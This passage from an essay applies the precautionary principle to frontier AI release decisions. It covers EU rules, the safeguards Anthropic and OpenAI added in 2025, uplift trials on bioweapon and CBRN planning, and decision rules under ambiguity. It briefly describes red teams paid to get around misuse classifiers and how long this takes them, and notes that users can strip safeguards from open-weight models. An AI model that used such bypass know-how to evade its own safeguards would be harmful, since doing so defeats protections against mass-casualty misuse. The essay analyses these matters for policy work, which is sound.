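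For an AI model, a developer could meet the minimum standard with test results, the judgement of specialists who have tried to misuse the model, or records of how people misused earlier models. Once that standard is met, inverse linkage would justify acting on weaker evidence of a pandemic risk than of a phishing risk. This resembles expected value, because a larger harm makes up for a lower probability. Unlike expected value, though, the rule doesn't require an exact probability, and it gives no weight to a threat that fails the minimum standard.

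It is harder to say how a developer should judge doubtful evidence. The philosophers Carter and Peterson call this an aggregation puzzle. In Hopster's example, a climate model gives an 18% probability that the West Antarctic ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, but the model may be inadequate. A developer might similarly have a rough test that puts h at 0.15 and a careful one that puts it at 0.03. If the minimum standard is 0.10, the developer has to decide how much to trust each test before it knows whether the rule applies. Hopster thinks the puzzle can be solved. In practice, though, whoever combines the evidence has considerable influence over the verdict, much as the person who lists the states does under maximin.

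### Picking an option or assigning the burden of proof

Some versions of the principle are decision rules for choosing among options. Gardiner's version, for example, applies maximin when certain conditions hold. Other versions determine who has to produce evidence and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. The Wingspread Statement has elements of both.

The burden of proof can decide a case even when the evidence and the standard stay the same. In the release example, general release has a higher expected value than defenders-first release only if h is below 0.18. Suppose a regulator adopts 0.18 as its standard, and the credible estimates of h still run from 0.05 to 0.30. If critics have to prove that h is above 0.18, they fail because some credible estimates are lower, and the general release goes ahead. If the developer has to prove that h is below 0.18, it fails because some credible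 estimates are higher, and the general release does not go ahead.

A practical reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that it has the model, the test results and the money to run more tests, while outsiders have little of this. If critics carry the burden, a developer may do better by not looking for dangers, since nobody else can easily find them. Shifting the burden to the developer gives it a reason to test, because it needs the results to get permission. However, a company that needs a favourable result also has a motive to design tests that produce one.

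What the developer has to prove also matters. Nobody could prove that a model good at finding software flaws is harmless, since even the lowest estimate of h in the example is 0.05. Requiring that proof would therefore amount to a ban. A developer could meet a requirement to show that the remaining danger is acceptable, but someone has to decide what is acceptable.

Sprenger offers a standard that avoids both extremes. He argues that precaution should guide how people build and use scientific models, rather than serve as a decision rule. On this view, a decision-maker has been careful enough about a hazard if several models with different structures all indicate that it is negligible. One reassuring economic model of climate change would not justify leaving emissions alone, even if it were the best available. For an AI release, the standard would mean finding negligible risk in, say, a controlled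 trial, a simulated attack and an analysis of past misuse. Three versions of the same multiple-choice test would not be enough, because they could all be wrong for the same reason.

When there is only one model, Sprenger recommends checking how far its inputs could be wrong. His example is a 1987 comparison of ways to save the Sumatran rhino, in which captive breeding had the highest expected utility. Policymakers adopted it, with disastrous results. A small captive population is vulnerable to accidents, and underestimating their probability can greatly change the expected utility. A later team reanalysed the problem with a method called info-gap, which selects the option that can tolerate the largest error in the best estimate and still give an acceptable result.

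The same method can be applied to the release example, with the probability of the overtaken state fixed at 0.2. If the developer requires an expected value of at least 0, general release remains acceptable until h reaches about 0.29 and defenders-first release until about 0.47, so info-gap selects defenders-first release. If the developer requires at least 20, the limits are about 0.16 for general release and 0.13 for defenders-first release, so info-gap selects general release. A developer with modest aims can therefore be more careful than one that needs a large benefit, but the method does not determine which aim is right.

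### The EU Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) refers to the precautionary principle by name. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers "systemic risks" from the most advanced models, including help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

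The principle is in a recital, one of the introductory statements that come before the commitments. Signatories "recognise the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment" of a risk. Under the recital, companies should therefore take into account "the extrapolation of current adoption rates and research and development trajectories" when they identify risks. The recital contains no duty to withhold a model or even to add a safeguard, so its remedy is weaker than Rio's.

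The commitments are much stronger, although they don't use the word "precautionary". A company may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add protections, reassess the model and, where necessary, restrict, withhold or recall it. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests may miss some of what a model can do, the model's abilities may improve after the assessment, and users may bypass the safeguards. Before release, it must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification. Together, these requirements form a burden-of-proof rule, since a company may not release a model on the basis of an inconclusive assessment.

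The rule's strictness depends on who defines "acceptable". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk. They must choose it in advance, which makes it harder to relax the level just before a launch. The public will see little of the reasoning, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions. The developer therefore carries the burden of proof, but it also sets the standard and is the first to judge whether its model meets that standard. The Code's test also covers only risk, so a model's benefits to defenders would count only if a company included them in its own criteria.

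Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign are presumed to comply with the Act, and those that refuse have to demonstrate compliance another way. CSET noted that OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic had expressed support, while Meta had said it would not sign.

### Adding safeguards without proof in 2025

In 2025, two developers each added extra protection to a specific model as a precaution. Both had set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require such protection, but neither had established that its model had reached the threshold.

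When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections as a precaution. The company requires these protections for models that can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it explained that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them but could not rule it out.

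Taken literally, "could not rule it out" is a very low standard, because hardly anyone can rule anything out. But Anthropic also had positive evidence. Opus 4 clearly outperformed the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic had judged Sonnet 3.7 far enough below the threshold to release it with ordinary protections. The test results and the testers' reports together probably amount to a realistic possibility in Hopster's sense.

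Anthropic's remedy was to release the model with more safeguards. It added classifiers, separate AI models that read what users send and what Opus 4 produces, and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outside researchers to report ways round the classifiers and strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights. It acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate requests and require moderately more computing power. It created exemptions for vetted users, such as organisations with a legitimate need for the blocked material, and said it might remove the extra protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

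OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the system could do this, and described its decision as precautionary. It also warned that its tests gave only a lower bound on the system's abilities, since better prompting or further training might reveal more.

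This was the first time OpenAI had assigned that level in biology, as Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted. The company launched the system with safeguards active, which according to Fortune (2025) included refusing requests that might help someone produce a bioweapon and flagging suspicious ones for expert review. OpenAI later gave the same precautionary reason for treating GPT-5's thinking model as High.

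Reactions to these decisions varied. *Risky Business*, from the security non-profit NTI, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was puzzled by the difference between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that a company merely treats as if it had, and wondered whether the provisional label meant that Anthropic had technically kept an earlier promise. The question is fair, because if other duties apply only once a model has definitely reached a threshold, a company could add the safeguards, leave the model's status unsettled and never face those duties. A deadline for settling that status would prevent this.

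In both cases, the companies required little evidence before acting, and the action they took was mild. This is close to Rio's weak principle, because uncertainty did not delay cost-effective protection. Neither company had to show that its model was safe before launching it, as the stricter reading of Wingspread would require.

Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy calls for a broader argument, a "risk-benefit determination". The company has to make the case for its models, so part of the burden of proof stays with it. But the case can rest on large benefits as well as small dangers, so defensive uplift can count in a model's favor, which it cannot under a threshold based only on harm.

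### The pause of November 2026

Anthropic went further in 2026. In an essay of 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported a pause on general release.

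Some coverage, including Johnson's, did not distinguish the pause from a separate decision to delay pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) explained that the company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the delay did not affect models already on sale. Ending the pause on general release depends on better classifiers, and Amodei set no date for it.

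The table sets out the four cases by harm, evidence and remedy.

| Case | Harm | Evidence that triggers the remedy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significant help with weapons of mass destruction | Threshold not ruled out | Extra safeguards, then general release |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Help for novices in causing severe biological harm | Threshold possible but not established | Extra safeguards, then general release |
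| European Commission, July 2025 | Systemic risks | Risks not shown to be acceptable | More protections, and no release until risks are acceptable |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Misuse of more capable models | Classifiers below the company's standard | No general release until classifiers improve |

Anthropic added classifiers in 2025 because it was unsure what a model could do, then stopped general release in 2026 because it had doubts about the classifiers. The 2026 decision comes closer to the strong principle, because the restriction stays until the company is satisfied with the protection. But Anthropic sets the standard and decides when it has met it, and it aims for adequate safeguards rather than proof of harmlessness.

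The pause is also much narrower than a halt to AI development, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls infeasible and undesirable. He argues that developers can make the risks very small through how they build and protect their models, and he rejects the view that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a pause makes sense when the company uses the time to reduce the danger. Waiting alone would achieve much less, unless it gives others time to prepare.

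### What the two remedies cost

In the release example, adding safeguards lowers expected value far less than refusing to release does. Suppose the developer has a fourth option, general release with classifiers. Its payoff is 50 in the favourable state, where the classifiers block some legitimate work; −40 in the harmful state, where they stop much of the misuse; and −10 in the overtaken state. With the original probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, its expected value is 29, compared with 30 for general release without classifiers and −16 for withholding.

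The classifiers therefore lose 1 point, and withholding loses 46. The next table shows that a difference remains across the whole range of credible probability estimates, with the overtaken state held at 0.2.

| Probability of the harmful state | General release | With classifiers | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38 | 33.5 | −16 |
| 0.10 | 30 | 29 | −16 |
| 0.30 | −2 | 11 | −16 |

Adding the classifiers loses 4.5 points if the danger is at the low end of the range and gains 13 if it is at the high end. A developer that doesn't know which estimate is right has good reason to add them, so the 2025 decisions look sensible. Withholding is worse than general release at every estimate in the range. At the low end, this is mostly because it gives up the benefits of the favourable state. At 0.30, the expected benefits and harms of general release in the favourable and harmful states cancel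 out, and withholding is worse because of the damage in the overtaken state. A developer could still defend withholding by rejecting these payoffs or the expected-value test, but not by pointing to uncertainty about h.

The amount of evidence a rule requires should therefore depend on its remedy. Inverse linkage keeps the remedy fixed and lowers the standard of evidence for worse harms. By the same reasoning, the standard should be higher for more burdensome remedies. Being unable to rule out a harm is a reasonable ground for a filter that occasionally inconveniences a biologist, but a poor one for keeping a useful model from every hospital and software company, unless the possible harm is far worse than anything in the example.

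These figures assume that the classifiers work. If attackers can easily get round them, the payoff in the harmful state falls back to −100 and the option's expected value falls to 23, which is lower than for general release without classifiers because the developer has the classifiers' drawbacks without their protection. Repairing them adds 60 points in the harmful state, which raises expected value by 6 points when h is 0.10 and by 18 when h is 0.30. Under expected value, a pause for repairs is worthwhile if this gain exceeds the value of the lost benefits and preparation time. A short pause with a clear technical goal could easily pass this test, but a long one might not. Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and if a pause lasts until a rival's model spreads, its results begin to resemble those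 of withholding.

Developers of open-weight models have fewer choices. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so a precautionary rule that calls for safeguards may in practice mean not publishing the weights at all, while the same rule can be a minor burden for a company that runs its model as a public service. An open-weight developer could still offer its model as a service and keep the weights private. A company that pauses general release can also let vetted defenders use the model in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

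## How imprecise estimates of offensive uplift are

In the release example, credible estimates of the harmful state's probability range from 0.05 to 0.30, which includes the break-even point of 0.18. Real estimates of offensive uplift can be much less precise. A trial measures only how well people do at a task, while an estimate of harm also requires the number of attacks, their success rate and the damage from each successful attack.

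### Three uplift trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the leading AI models without the usual misuse classifiers, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

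The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The interval is wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

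"No significant difference" is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the improvement at 1.42 times, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. In *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, Quiggin (2004) points out that the scientific habit of assuming no effect until the evidence is strong is cautious only when it is safe to act on that assumption. It may not be safe when the AI could help someone make a weapon.

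Trials on computer-based tasks have found much more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts without AI on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. The study was less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten participants each answered many questions, alternating between working with and without AI, while the other 47 typically did one coding task. A few participants also found some of the questions online.

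In the third trial, which covered planning, 527 novices drafted plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased AI model and some without (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had AI help. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people revising one. Only the radiological plans met that test. Amazon, which ran the study with a consultancy, then added protections, after which the model no longer produced material uplift.

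Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the success rates are specialists' opinions. Because those opinions could differ widely, the researchers called in another rater when two scores on a 0–100% scale were 30 points or more apart. A pass-or-fail verdict also leaves out how close a result came to the threshold, so "no material uplift" in biology could mean no effect at all or an effect just below the threshold.

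The narrower of the two intervals comes from the test that is less like a real attack. Answering a biology question takes hours and many people succeed, so a small study can measure uplift fairly well. Laboratory work takes weeks and most people fail, which makes uplift harder to measure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reaches the related conclusion that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work. A developer that runs only the easy tests will get a precise estimate of uplift on tasks that differ from a real attack.

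Trial results also go out of date quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. The original analysis recorded 56 participants in the AI group as requesting the right DNA fragments for one task, but only 29 of them had a workable combination of fragments and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Bad advice from the models may therefore explain much of the failure that readers had put down to a lack of practical skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. One of the trial's organisers wrote in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what happens outside them.

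### From laboratory success to deaths per year

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models one threat, a lone attacker who engineers a virus to start an epidemic. The model multiplies the number of people with relevant training by the share who could make the virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. Righetti compares a baseline with a future in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. The brackets show 90% ranges.

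| Estimate | Baseline | With the assumed AI help | Top of range ÷ bottom, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) | 24 |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 85 |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | about 250 |

The range is already wide for the number of capable people, which a trial could help estimate. It more than triples once the model includes how many of them would try and how often an attack would spread. Righetti assumes that about one science graduate in 30 million would try in a given year and that AI would double this rate, but no experiment can check either figure. The range triples again when the model includes the number of deaths in an epidemic, which Righetti puts between 100,000 and 10 million.

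The laboratory trial gives some evidence about the top row. Its raw counts give a 95% interval for the difference in success rates of roughly 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. This is evidence that mid-2025 models did not produce the 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario, at least on simplified tasks. But even a perfect trial would not reduce the uncertainty in the rest of the chain.

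The ratio between the two columns varies much less than the figures in them, because the same unknown death toll enters both. AI help multiplies expected deaths by about seven in the central estimate and by eight or nine at the ends of the range. This steadiness is partly artificial, since the scenario takes the 10-point rise as given. The ratio is useful for deciding whether a model increases the risk. It is less useful for weighing the harm against benefits, because whether a sevenfold increase is worth accepting may depend on how large the risk was to begin with.

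Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median estimate for the AI scenario was 8,000 deaths a year, with a median 90% range of 550 to 250,000. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI gained several specified abilities. The two exercises cover different events, so their absolute estimates aren't comparable, but AI raises the chance of an epidemic by a similar factor in both, about six for the reviewers and five for the larger survey.

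A median doesn't show how far individuals disagree. On the broader question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group gave a probability of 0.25 and a group of sceptics gave 0.001, a 250-fold difference. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after respondents saw the laboratory trial's results, but respondents also saw each other's forecasts, so some may simply have moved towards the group. The respondents predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. In Righetti's model, an elevenfold rise in the number of capable people raises the chance of an epidemic sevenfold, so a much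 larger share of the uplift carries through to the final risk.

Cyberattacks are common enough to leave better records, but the uncertainty follows a similar pattern. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a typical scenario, in which a criminal group sends targeted phishing messages to a large American company. The scenario's six components are the number of such groups, their attempts per year, three probabilities of getting past successive obstacles, and the damage from a success. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts estimated inputs of this kind for one scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They disagreed far more about numbers of attackers, attempts and damage than about probabilities of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed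 1, while a damage estimate has no upper limit. They also disagreed more when the hypothetical AI could do harder tasks, so disagreement was widest for the models that would worry a developer most. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

### The uplift model in a safety case

A developer can still try to turn such estimates into a release decision. One way is a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build one around an uplift model that takes safeguards into account. It concerns novices with little money, and its main variable is the time they are willing to spend:

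expected yearly harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) is the distribution of time that attackers invest. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. As in Anterola and colleagues' formula, the uplift is the harm with the model, here including its safeguards, minus the harm without it.

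The estimate accounts for safeguards by measuring how much they delay an attacker. The developer pays a red team to try to get around the safeguards and extract answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long this takes. An attacker who spends three months getting past the safeguards has three months less for the attack.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 10 attempts a year and each success does $100 million of damage. Half the attackers give up after one month and half after six. Without AI, the one-month attackers never succeed and the six-month attackers succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate is 1%, so expected harm is $10 million a year. An unprotected model raises the two success rates to 2% and 10%, and expected harm to $60 million. If safeguards use up half of every attacker's time, the six-month attackers succeed only as often as they would in three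 months with the unprotected model, say 5% of the time, and the one-month attackers never succeed. Expected harm is then $25 million, so the model's uplift is $15 million a year with safeguards, compared with $50 million without them.

The red team can measure the lost time, but experts have to guess the number of attempts and the damage. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 3 to 30 and the damage from $30 million to $300 million, the uplift lies between $1.35 million and $135 million, a hundredfold range even if the red team's measurement is exact.

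Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and write that some of its six assumptions are false, though a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed, whereas Righetti expects AI to lead more people to try. Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They also have red-teaming continue after release, so that the developer doesn't rely on a single calculation made beforehand. If the estimated risk is heading over the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

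Choosing a pessimistic value for each doubtful input can overstate the uplift, because pessimism multiplies across inputs just as uncertainty does. If a developer triples its best estimates of the attempts, the damage and the added chance of success, the resulting uplift is 27 times its best estimate, even though each choice seemed prudent by itself. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations which are too conservative "risk 'crying wolf'" and burden companies unnecessarily. A company that has held back three models because of such figures may not take the fourth warning seriously. It also has trouble finding out whether the earlier warnings were false, since nobody had the chance to misuse those models. It is better to report a best estimate with its range and decide separately how cautious to be, which is how the rules for sets of probabilities work.

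### Harms that nobody has listed

All these ranges cover only harms that someone thought of. Leaving out a harm that nobody has imagined has the same effect on the estimate as giving it a probability of zero. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with medicine. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it costs. With advanced AI, even the list of things to look for is incomplete. Analysts also tend to infer future dangers from past ones, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

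They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Their procedure tries to move events out of the last group:

1. A team writes detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes, including what causes them and what might limit them.
2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how likely each scenario is and how much it would cost.
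3. Decision-makers combine the estimates into summary figures, and the cycle starts again.

Insurers already make similar estimates for terrorism. In 2024, a US government programme required them to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with a specified wind direction, although no such attack had happened.

The procedure can also reduce fear. A vague worry that AI might "bring down the economy" is hard to dismiss, but once someone writes it out as a series of events, an underwriter can see that several of them are unlikely. It can also increase fear, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture even though it makes the story less probable. Keeping the writers and underwriters apart probably helps. It can't help with scenarios the writers never think of, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their approach won't eliminate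 deep ambiguity.

### Are most surprises bad?

An incomplete list is a reason for caution only if the missing items are mostly bad, and Quiggin argues that they are. His incompleteness hypothesis is that formal models of a decision always leave something out, that this generally makes their estimates too optimistic, and that the error is larger for problems people understand less well. Picking the option with the highest expected value then favours poorly understood options. The best evidence comes from investment projects, where forecasts have typically overestimated returns. Like Sprenger, Quiggin concludes that precaution should be a constraint on how people make decisions rather than a separate decision rule.

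In the release table, general release has an expected value of 30 and defenders-first release has 22. If the estimate for general release is too high by 12 points and the estimate for defenders-first release by 3, the true values are 18 and 19, and defenders-first release is the better option. A larger error for general release is plausible, since far more people would use the model in ways nobody planned.

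In the laboratory trial, though, forecasters overestimated the danger, at least for that year's models. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, and only 5% did. The direction of the error may depend mainly on who makes the estimate. Investment forecasts usually come from people who want the project and mostly leave out costs, while a safety team asked to list dangers will leave out benefits.

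Defenders can benefit from surprises. Users find new applications for a model after its release, and some will be protective. Defenders also have more reason to share what they discover, so one hospital's useful trick can spread to others, while criminal groups have good reason to keep theirs secret. But attackers search deliberately for whatever the developer overlooked, and one bad surprise can do permanent damage. Quiggin's hypothesis therefore seems strongest for irreversible steps such as publishing weights. Withholding a model has unknown consequences too. Quiggin makes a similar point about energy, where restricting nuclear power may lead to more coal use.

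A developer that can't predict the direction of surprises may still be able to bound their size. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) adds a leftover state for everything unlisted and puts bounds on its payoffs instead of a probability distribution. Suppose the developer can argue that no surprise would make either early general release or withholding more than 20 points better than defenders-first release, though one might make early general release 200 points worse. The largest regret for defenders-first release then stays at 30, and it remains the choice under minimax regret. This result depends on whether the bounds are believable, but people can at least argue about them.

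### Belief and Plausibility

Even for listed harms, a single probability can mix up which way the evidence leans with how much evidence there is. Lohn proposes reporting the two separately and illustrates the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three.

Suppose you can see three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star while the other two are blank. Lohn uses Belief to mean how strongly the evidence supports rolling a star. It is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star. It is 4/6, because two sides are definitely blank and the other four have or might have a star. A person who had to give one probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three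 unseen sides. If you saw all six, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be the same number.

Lohn writes such judgements as three figures that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. A policymaker who is given a probability of 0.25 for an AI catastrophe can't tell whether it stands for [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first is the view of someone who has complete evidence and finds catastrophe fairly unlikely. The second is the view of someone who knows almost nothing and whose limited evidence is three to one against catastrophe. For the second person, catastrophe has a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997.

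Suppose a developer in the release example assesses the evidence about the harmful state as [0.05, 0.70, 0.25], with 0.05 for, 0.70 against and 0.25 unknown. Belief is then 0.05 and Plausibility is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, which are the ends of the range used earlier. If the developer ignored the 0.25 and reduced the rest to a single probability, the result would be 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.07. That is well below the break-even point of 0.18, so the developer would choose general release without noticing that a quarter of the judgement was ignorance. Reporting both Belief and Plausibility makes that ignorance visible. It also shows what more testing could achieve, since Plausibility would fall to 0.05 if all the missing evidence turned out to be reassuring.

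Lohn cautions that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability, especially after an analyst combines estimates from experts who contradict each other. The three figures are also still judgements, and an expert who is overconfident about a probability may be just as overconfident about how little is unknown. Lohn suggests that an analyst can discount for this. If an expert gives [0.2, 0.8, 0] and the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable, the figures become [0.06, 0.24, 0.70], though the 30% then has to be justified too. The simplest part of the proposal is probably the most practical, which is to ask every expert two separate questions: how strong is the evidence that the harm will occur, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

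### Is defensive uplift any easier to measure?

There is little sign that defensive benefits are measured more precisely than offensive uplift. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment on whether AI helps ordinary software developers fix security flaws under time pressure. Each participant works on some tasks with AI and some without, which removes much of the noise from differences in skill. Even so, the researchers calculated that they needed 60 valid participants to detect a medium-sized effect. Such a study could easily miss a smaller benefit, even though that benefit would add up to a great deal across millions of programmers.

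Defense also takes several steps. Someone has to find a flaw, write a fix and get people to install it, and the fix prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have used that flaw. Mosk's finding that early access more than doubled firms' disclosed vulnerabilities concerns the first step. Nobody can observe prevented attacks, so their number is at least as hard to estimate as the number of people who would attempt an attack.

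The tasks in the biology laboratory trial required ordinary research skills, many of which a novice would also need to help develop a vaccine. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is therefore about as informative for beneficial uses by novices as for harmful ones.

Damage per attack is one of the worst uncertainties, but it can drop out of the comparison when a model helps attackers and defenders with the same kind of attack. If a model lets criminals succeed 40 more times a year and lets defenders stop 60 more similar attacks, society is better off however much damage each attack does. The developer then needs only the two counts, though if their ranges were 10 to 90 and 20 to 100, it couldn't tell whether the model did more good than harm. Damage per attack still matters when the kinds of attack differ, as when a model prevents many small thefts but makes one epidemic slightly more likely.

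## Ambiguity aversion: choosing by the least favourable probabilities

If a developer's evidence supports a range of probabilities, each option has a range of expected values, and someone must decide how to weight that range. Ambiguity-averse rules give extra weight to the low end, and the strictest uses only the lowest value. These rules still take account of the evidence about probabilities, so they are usually less extreme than maximin.

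### Ellsberg's urn

The standard illustration is a thought experiment from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), by the decision theorist Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player bets on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn and wins $100 if the bet is right. The player first chooses between betting on red and on black, and then between betting on "red or yellow" and on "black or yellow".

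Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. Both times they took the bet with known odds, 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow". But no single probability for black fits both choices. Someone who prefers red to black seems to think black has a probability below 1/3, but if they also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", they seem to think it is above 1/3. Maximin doesn't explain the choices either, because every bet has the same worst outcome, winning nothing.

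Ellsberg concluded that people respond to the quality of their information as well as to the outcomes and their likelihoods. Ambiguity is high when information is scarce, unreliable or conflicting, so even plentiful evidence doesn't remove it if experts disagree. Estimates of offensive uplift rest on information with all three problems.

Ellsberg gathered the answers informally, and it is uncertain how strong the attitude is. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the odds at which people become indifferent between known and unknown bets on a similar urn, and they found ambiguity aversion only as a secondary phenomenon. Still, some experts kept to their choices after careful thought, including Leonard Savage, even though the usual answers violate his axioms of rational choice.

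### The lowest expected value

Twenty-five years later, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the attitude an exact form. They suggest that a person with too little information to settle on one set of odds considers several. Let C be the collection of probability distributions that the person takes seriously, where a distribution gives every state a probability. Maxmin expected utility is then the rule:

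choose the option a with the largest value of min Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

The sum runs over the states, and the minimum runs over the distributions p in C. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected value under every distribution in C and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. A bet on red scores $33 and a bet on black scores $0, because there may be no black balls. "Black or yellow" scores $67 and "red or yellow" scores $33. The rule therefore reproduces both common choices, red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow".

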